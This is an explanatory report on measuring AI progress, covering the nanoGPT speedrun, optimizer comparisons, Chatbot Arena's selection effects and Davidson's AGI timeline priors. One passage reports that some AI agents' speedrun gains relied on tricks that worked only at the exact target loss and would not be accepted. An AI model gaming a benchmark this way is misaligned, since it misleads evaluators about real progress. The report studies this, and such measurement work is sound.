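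The historical rates come from years when compute was growing fast. If part of the measured progress came from using more compute with a few older ideas, that part would stop when compute stopped growing, and the historical rate would be too high for a forecast with fixed compute. Tadepalli says the model does not cover limits on training compute. Epoch AI considers a self-sustaining acceleration less likely for this reason, but adds that the limit may be weaker for progress from better data.

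## The nanoGPT speedrun: a public record of improvements by many contributors

Estimates of efficiency gains at the frontier are uncertain partly because the leading companies disclose little about how they train their models. The nanoGPT speedrun is a much smaller case in which almost everything is public. It is an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Each record has a date, named contributors and code that anyone can run.

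### The rules and the records

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires entrants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. At a loss of 3.28, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28). Entrants may change the model's design, the training procedure and the code, but not the text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average meets the target.

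The target comes from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. That run took 45 minutes. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives 77.5 seconds for the same result. Either way, training had become about 35 times as fast in two years. These are some of the main steps:

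| Date | Time | Main change | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point | Andrej Karpathy and others |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word order | Keller Jordan |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer | Keller Jordan, Jeremy Bernstein |
| October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several updates to the model's design | Grad62304977, Keller Jordan |
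| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool | KoszarskyB |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Five changes in one entry | Six contributors |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | Changes found by an AI system | Recursive |

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters.

Recent records improve on the previous time by much less than the early ones did. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. The one that worked added a correction to six of the model's layers, using 36 adjustable numbers to set its strength. This lowered the loss slightly, which let the students shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Without the correction, the shorter run missed the target loss.

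Counting advances is easier here than in the earlier cases, because an entry qualifies if it reaches the same loss in less time. Nobody has to decide whether an idea is important enough, as the Median Group did, or estimate how hard a benchmark is, as Epoch AI does.

Machines with the same chips run at slightly different speeds, so the maintainers credit entrants with the improvement they measure on their own machine. In one case, the standing record was 86.10 seconds, but its code took 86.74 seconds when an entrant reran it. The entrant's new code took 86.22 seconds. That was slower than the standing record but 0.52 seconds faster than the rerun, so the maintainers lowered the official record to 85.58 seconds.

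The rules have also changed. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a compiler setting and began timing some previously untimed steps. The same code then took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. This 3.8-second increase is more than six times the time the Yale students saved.

### More records, slower progress

Whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on whether it is measured by the number of records or by the fall in training time. The table uses the natural logarithm of training time, so a 10% cut counts the same in a 40-minute run as in a two-minute run. The second period starts from the retimed 21st record.

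| | May 2024 to January 2025 | February 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New records | 20 | 56 |
| New records a year | 30 | 50 |
| Training time | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes |
| Yearly fall in log time | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| Average cut per record | 13% | 1.3% |

From the first period to the second, progress sped up by a factor of about 1.7 when measured by the number of records, but slowed by more than 80% when measured by log training time. Training speed increased about 60-fold a year in the first period and 1.9-fold a year in the second.

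Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. In an April study, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Muon was the only idea among the first 20 records that contributors invented for the speedrun. A third of the later records, set while training time was falling more slowly, were based on invented ideas. Training became 31 times faster by March 2026, with ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributing a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6.

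Two analyses that METR cites estimate that compute efficiency has improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since GPT-2 was trained in 2019. The speedrun's later pace is fairly close to this, although code that uses the chips better can also shorten a run. The early pace was much faster because contributors could apply several years of other people's work in a few months.

Even the slower period was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. A commenter on that post had thought the competition was saturated. An analyst would have estimated almost no progress from the first half of 2025 but rapid progress from the months starting in July.

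Progress looks steadier when measured by working time. In a July study, METR (2026) estimated that contributors spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun up to April 2026. After the 19th record, each 1% cut in training time took around 16 hours of work, and this amount did not clearly rise as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Before that record, a 1% cut took less than a tenth as much work, because contributors were mostly applying known techniques. An invented idea took about eight times as much work per 1% cut as an imported one.

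These hours are rough estimates. METR had a language model estimate the effort behind each entry from its code and discussion, then multiplied the totals by 1.58 to match what two contributors remembered about six records. The figures exclude most of the work behind published papers. They also exclude much general thinking, which one contributor estimated at 500 hours over a year.

### Credit in order of arrival

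The speedrun credits each record's contributors with the difference between their time and the previous record time. On a log scale, these credits add up to the total improvement, but they depend on the order in which the ideas were added.

Suppose four ideas each make training 10% faster when added alone to the same starting code. If the gains were independent, all four together would make it 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times as fast. Now suppose that 6% of each gain has the same source, because all four ideas make training more stable and so permit a higher learning rate. Each idea then has a separate effect of 1.10/1.06, or 1.038, and the combined gain is only

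1.06 × 1.038⁴ = 1.23.

The first idea to enter the speedrun would get credit for 10%, and each of the other three for 3.8%. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, so it would give the four ideas equal credit, but the leaderboard records only one order.

Improvements also stay credited on the leaderboard even if they later stop helping. Good evidence that this can happen comes from a separate track of the competition, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that one AI agent on this track, running the model Kimi K3, added a new way of rescaling the training updates, found that two mechanisms behind its previous record no longer helped, and deleted them. In an earlier experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*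 (2026), researchers had an agent remove components one at a time and retune some settings. This saved about 20 steps because some components were doing harm. Each component could have helped when the agent first added it, and a history of records would still list that original gain.

Contributors may also get credit for work done elsewhere, because the leaderboard lists the people who brought a tool into the speedrun rather than those who built it. KoszarskyB's record of November 2024 cut the time by 30%, but METR describes the contribution as essentially a switch to FlexAttention, which the developers of the PyTorch software library had just released. An earlier record came from upgrading PyTorch itself.

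The speedrun also does not divide credit within an entry. The first record below three minutes combined five changes by six people and cut the time by 4.8%. If submitted separately, the changes might have set five records.

Crediting contributors by number of records gives very different results from crediting them by speed-up. The two contributors whom METR interviewed set 25 of the first 82 records (30%) but supplied 12% of the total speed-up. The top ten of the 38 contributors supplied 90% of it.

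### When separate gains do not add up

An entrant in the speedrun has to beat the best existing code. Researchers who publish separate papers can choose their own baseline, and a weak one makes almost any method look good. In the example of the four ideas, careful tuning of the starting code alone might have produced the shared 6%. The four ideas together would then improve on the tuned code by a factor of 1.16, even though four papers could each correctly report a 10% gain over the untuned code.

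Search technology offers a well-known case. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared results published between 1998 and 2008 on shared document collections from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that search had improved over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from that evaluation.

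*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) qualifies this conclusion. The 2009 study's graphs compared many short-query experiments against a best score that usually came from longer descriptions of what the user wanted. On every collection, more than one published short-query result beat the best original short-query score, and on some collections most did. The decade brought some progress, but far less than the number of reported improvements suggests.

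Armstrong and colleagues also tested combinations of common techniques in one search engine. The gains added up on average, but the benefit of each technique depended on which others were used. Kharazmi and colleagues later tested newer techniques on many systems and found that a significant gain over a weak baseline poorly predicted a gain over a strong one. Some techniques made strong systems worse. Testing against several weak baselines did not solve the problem.

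Similar problems affect research on optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard choice for training language models, and the inventors of its rivals have mostly claimed to speed up training by 1.4 to 2 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and found that several earlier studies had used a poorly tuned AdamW, with settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the rivals.

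To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, in three phases:

1. On six combinations of model size and amount of data, they varied one setting at a time while holding the others fixed. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 and continued until no change helped.
2. On six larger combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale.
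3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size found a loss within 0.003 of the one the formulas gave.

The paper defined speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount a rival optimizer needs. No rival exceeded 1.4-fold. The best reached 1.3- to 1.4-fold on the smallest models but only about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, where their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW, but it was based on much smaller models.

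Comparing optimizers before the end of training could also mislead, because their ranking sometimes changed as the learning rate fell in the final stretch. Muon was best with small and moderate amounts of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it with more. The original Soap study had tuned AdamW independently, and the 1.4-fold speedup it claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

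The speedrun's figure for Muon holds up well by this standard. Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and an improved version cut it to 22.3 a week later. The combined factor of 1.41 is close to the gain measured for models of similar size, although the speedrun measures training time rather than the amount of training text. Jordan had already tuned the learning rate in the previous record, so the gain did not come from correcting a neglected baseline.

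### AI agents as contributors

The public history also lets researchers compare AI agents with humans on the same problem. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the speed-up of the next, either without hints or with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. A summary of the paper reports that across 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up.

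AI agents have since set records too. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to an AI system together with a human. METR judged the ideas behind all four to be shallow or moderate, but much like those in recent human entries. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. Recursive's record in June cut the training time by another 3%. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1% reduction, people would need about 48 hours to achieve the same gain.

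The published record doesn't show how much computing power or how many failed attempts such a gain took. METR therefore ran its own agents on the code of the 78th record and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and chips. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve equal gains. The agent would achieve more than a human for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

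Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. With human work priced at $2,500 per 1%, their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. Repeated runs showed that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came only from selecting lucky results. The horizons depend heavily on the price assumed for human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 at $1,000 per 1% and rises to $14,400 at $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, since some of the others relied on tricks that worked only at the exact target.

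An agent may also remember methods from later records. When METR started agents from the 12th record, Opus 4.7 proposed a method from the 14th and called it a known improvement. METR excluded those runs. The models showed no knowledge of records after the 78th.

Prime Intellect let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on the optimizer track for about two weeks, and they made some 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990, but it built heavily on methods that people had just posted. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

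In Prime Intellect's later experiment, 18 models without internet access tried to reduce the number of training steps from a baseline of 3,290. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, while the latest human claim was 2,600. It closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim without seeing the human solutions during the run. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, so on this task agents could produce much of the measured progress without new kinds of ideas. Most found similar ideas, but the better ones did more to separate real gains from noise and retested old ideas after the code had changed.

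### From a two-minute run to frontier models

Some of the speedrun's advances carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, adopted Muon or a variant of it. Their choice shows that the idea was usable at that scale, but not how much compute it saved. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's other methods are unlikely to scale.

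The rules exclude several sources of frontier progress. Entrants can't use better training text, although in Patel and Han's experiments, newer data improved efficiency more than newer recipes did. The speedrun also covers only pretraining, so it includes no reinforcement learning and doesn't test whether a model can reason or use tools.

Advances that matter at larger scale can also go unnoticed in a run of less than two minutes. The Yale students tried several optimizers that build up information slowly during training. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps, but their whole run lasted only about 1,450. AdEMAMix didn't set a record, but djdumpling thinks optimizers of this kind might succeed on the speedrun's track for larger models.

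## Chatbot Arena: how the number of attempts changes the apparent leader

Entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun must submit enough runs to show that a record isn't luck. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes, by contrast lets a developer test many versions of a model in private, and publishes a score only for a version that the developer releases. If the versions are equally good, the highest score is due to luck, so a developer that makes more attempts can climb the ranking without building a better model.

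### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. If models A and B have strengths ξ_A and ξ_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

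P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B))).

This is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site then rescales them to look like chess ratings, a change that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls purely cosmetic. In terms of the published ratings R, the formula becomes

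P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

In the week of November 16–22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. With a 24-point lead, Carbon should win 53.4% of its decided battles against Fable 5.2 (1/(1 + 10^(−24/400))). Against Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, it should win 55.6%. When scores are this close, small errors can change the order of the models.

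Chiang and colleagues allowed for this by ranking models by their confidence intervals. A model drops a place only when another model's whole interval lies above its own. Under that rule, the first three models in the November list would share first place, because Carbon's interval of 1,517 to 1,537 overlaps those of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon.

### The service today

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By July, its text ranking covered 369 models and 7.15 million votes, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). The company also ranks models on images, video, web development and search. Its ranking of AI agents, added in June, is based on signs of success or failure in real work, such as how often users correct the agent.

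Blind votes still decide the text ranking, but since May some of them have come from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so Arena added corrections for both. The company sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers, and reported an annualized run rate of $100 million in June 2026.

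### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site rarely showed its models to voters.

Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles by asking the unnamed models who they were and who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. The separate ranking for image understanding had another 16 from Meta. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them and 14 remained unidentified. The researchers found no private variants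 from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues also noticed how quickly the leader could change. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Developing a new model takes more than a week, so they inferred that Google had been testing several versions at once.

A separate problem was that Meta's published entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customized to please human raters. LMArena said Meta should have made that clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the ordinary version did much worse. Developers who want a score published at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

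### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten errors is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x/σ)^10, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this probability to one half gives a median of 1.50σ for the highest error, and integrating over the same distribution gives an average of 1.54σ. The chance that all ten ratings fall below the true value is about one in a thousand (0.5^10).

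Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on n votes in evenly matched battles has a standard error of about 347/√n points. Carbon had 4,262 votes, so its 95% interval would be ±10 points, which matches the published interval. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected best, in standard errors above the true rating | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
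|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

A gain of 9.8 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.4%. But it would have lifted the tenth model in the November list to fifth place.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but this noise is also why choosing the higher score is misleading. With standard errors of about 11 points, the scores of two identical models should differ by 12 points on average, so a developer that publishes only the better one gets an apparent gain of about 6 points on average.

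### Keeping a model that really is better

Developers usually test variants that differ in training data or settings, and some are better than others. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement adds an error of 6.3. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21, and the best of them should be about 32 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 20²/21², or 91%, of the variance, so about 29 of the 32 points are a real gain and only 3 are selection error. This error is smaller than the 9.8 points for identical variants because which variant comes first depends more on quality than on luck.

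Much of the disagreement over the size of the effect comes from whether the variants are assumed to differ in quality. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For identical variants, the researchers' formula gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that runs high, and the exact figure is the 14.3 in the table. The two sides are therefore only a few points apart on selection error. The larger figures depend on the variants differing in quality, and most of such a gain would remain however many new votes were collected.

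There is little evidence of how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably not all noise, but one pair isn't enough to estimate the typical spread.

Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable when the ranking is used to choose a chatbot. The ranking is less useful for comparing research groups, because it may compare one group's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt. In another simulation, the researchers showed that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one by having more attempts.

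### Unequal access to voters' prompts

A developer that tests more variants also sees more of what voters ask. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2% over the period studied, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's sampled battles, but Reka's only model never exceeded 3.3%. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

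Arena disputed an 8.8% share for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ because the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

This data is useful for training because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. They tested each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU,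 an older test of academic knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the training did not make the model better in general.

The final win rate is 112% higher than the first, but Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. ArenaHard results agree closely with the site's ranking across ordinary models, but that agreement may weaken for a model trained on the same kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style questions, but it doesn't measure how many rating points the model would gain.

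### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity to test. By its count, it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. Letting every developer do this still favours companies with many variants to test.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and to limit each developer to a stated number of private tests, for example three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows several variants per model and lets developers withdraw them, and Arena shares the results privately with the developer. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It has also released its ranking code, which reweights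 votes so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains.

Arena's main response to selection error, since September 2025, has been to label a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes have no selection error, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, the error shrinks only gradually. A model with a 9.8-point error from 3,000 private votes would still have an error of 5.9 points after 2,000 fresh votes (9.8 × 3,000/5,000) and 1 point after 27,000. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the error at once, though the rating would be less precise at first. In July 2026, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings to votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason in its changelog.

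Even without private testing, the model that leads a ranking is likely to have been lucky. Gemini 4 Argon led in early October with 1,525 points from 4,892 votes, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By late November, it had 1,520 points from 27,193 votes. One would expect a fall of this size after a lucky start, but new opponents or a different mix of prompts could also have caused it.

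### More groups, more records

The same arithmetic applies when the attempts come from different research groups. Suppose five groups each release two models a year, and the ratings of all ten vary randomly around the same average. The first model sets a record automatically. The second beats it with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on, because each of the models so far is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records is

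1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.9.

Twenty such groups would release forty models and set 4.3 records on average. With a standard deviation of 21 points, the expected top rating would be 45 points above the average instead of 32, even though no group's typical model has improved. An extra group raises the expected number of records here just by entering its models, whereas in the earlier Poisson example it raised the field's count by making advances of its own.

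If most of the spread between models reflects real differences in quality, users get a better model and the frontier has moved, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the groups' research had sped up.

However, extra entries can't keep the frontier rising for years unless the models also improve, because each tenfold increase in the number of entries adds only about 2.3 records. Arena ranked about 50 models in January 2024 and 369 in July 2026. If all their scores had varied around one fixed level, the increase would have added about two records in those two and a half years.

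### Reporting the number of attempts

A similar problem arises in language research, where authors often report only the best of many training runs. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) recommended reporting the expected score of the best model as a function of the search budget, measured as number of settings tried or total training time. When they applied this method to published results, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy ranged from hours to weeks.

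Suppose Developer A's variants average 1,490 points and Developer B's average 1,495, both with a standard deviation of 10, and each developer publishes only its best score. If A tests 27 variants and B tests two, their expected published scores are 1,510 and 1,501. A appears to lead by 9 points, but if each tested five variants, the expected scores would be 1,502 for A and 1,507 for B. A plot of expected best score against the number of variants would show B ahead whenever both test the same number.

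A researcher can estimate such a curve from trials already run. If four trials scored 60, 62, 64 and 70, the expected best of two is the average of the higher scores in the six possible pairs, or 66.7. Dodge and colleagues' formula in effect allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which lowers the estimate to 66. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula is biased and tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased alternative.

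Either version assumes that the trials are independent. But developers usually learn from one variant before they build the next, so their tenth attempt should be better than their first for reasons other than luck. The number of attempts is still worth reporting, but the curve can't be used to predict what another developer would achieve with the same budget.

IT之家's weekly Arena lists include each model's rating, margin of error, number of votes and price, but not how many variants its developer tried. METR's speedrun experiment, which compared AI agents with humans at equal spending, came much closer to the 2019 recommendation. Arena already has the private scores, so it could do something similar by publishing each developer's expected best score for one, five and ten variants, without identifying any unreleased model.

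## Davidson's forecast: the same history counted in years, researcher-years and compute

A developer that makes more attempts gets a higher score on Chatbot Arena because it publishes only the best one. The number of attempts also matters when all of them have failed, since a long run of failures suggests that a task is hard. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) treated the years without artificial general intelligence (AGI) as failed trials and estimated the chance that researchers would succeed by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson did the work for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

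Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. Forecasting from this information doesn't require scoring models or dividing credit for a gain, so it is easy to see how the definition of a trial affects the result. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a fixed percentage rise in researcher-years, and 15% when it was a fixed percentage rise in training compute.

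### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

The method starts from a puzzle by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which asks how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

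For AGI, every year so far is a failed trial, so after N failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of failing for another 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule is too optimistic about the years after 1956. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long a trial lasts. The founders of the field should therefore have been 91% sure of building AGI within ten years if a trial lasts one year, 83% sure if it lasts two years, and 99% sure if it lasts one month. After 64 years of failure, the length of a trial hardly matters, since monthly trials also give 20% for 2036. But the optimism about the early years still inflates that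 figure.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule that does not depend on the unit. If something has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(n + m). For AGI this is again 20% (16/80). But after only one year without AGI, the formula would have given it a 50% chance of arriving the next year. To avoid that, a forecaster needs some information about how long such projects usually take.

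### Sixty-four failed years

Davidson adds a little of this information, which is why the result is a "semi-informative" prior, a starting estimate for others to adjust as they consider more evidence. It has four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success that a sensible observer would have given the first trial. The number of *virtual successes* sets how quickly failures lower that chance. The start date determines when failures begin to count, and the trial definition determines what counts as one. If the first-trial probability is 1/K and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

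1 / (K + n/v).

Suppose K is 100 and 50 trials have failed. The estimate falls from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/105 too small and the drop to 1/600 too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising when each trial had a 1% chance of success. The main analysis uses one virtual success.

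The first-trial probability comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that failed, so Davidson conservatively gives a serious field a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest 1/170, roughly the chance that an open one is resolved in the next year. The rarity of technologies that transform society suggests a figure below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess.

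With K at 300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of another 16 failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%. The denominator is the sum of 299, 64 and 16. With one virtual success, the forecast always has this form:

future trials / (K − 1 + past trials + future trials).

K − 1 is the number of trials within which the observer originally gave success an even chance, in this case 299 years.

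Six decades without AGI lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, because ignoring all 64 failures would give 16/315, or 5.1%. The first-trial probability matters much more. A value of 1/100 gives a forecast of 8.9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would lead to a forecast of about 15%.

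People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start counting in 5000 BC. The forecast then falls to 0.2%, because a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as 2020. To correct for this, Davidson replaces calendar time with a rough measure of technological progress, weighting each year by the rate of progress at the time, estimated from the growth of French income per person. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to only 139 trials, and the forecast is 3.1%.

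### Counting researcher-years

For the second clock, a trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Doubling that total takes about 70 trials, because 1.01^70 is roughly 2.

Davidson counts percentage rises in research effort because nobody knows, even to an order of magnitude, how much AGI requires. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would put most of the probability of AGI's arrival within a period of about 20 years. Percentage rises also fit a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A depends on total researcher-years R through A = k·R^m, where k and m are constants. If m is 2, each 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%, whether the field has a hundred researchers or a million. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

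A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year cannot carry over to the new unit, because one year may now contain several trials. Davidson converts it by requiring the two units to agree for a field that grows at a typical rate. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. At that rate a year contains 4.23 trials (ln 1.043 / ln 1.01), so 299 years become 1,265 trials and the new first-trial probability is 1/1,266.

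AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson uses 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which makes 10.5 trials a year. The 64 years to 2020 then contain 671 failed trials and the following 16 years contain 168 new ones. The forecast is

168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%,

nearly double the calendar figure. At 4.3% growth it would have stayed at 4.2%.

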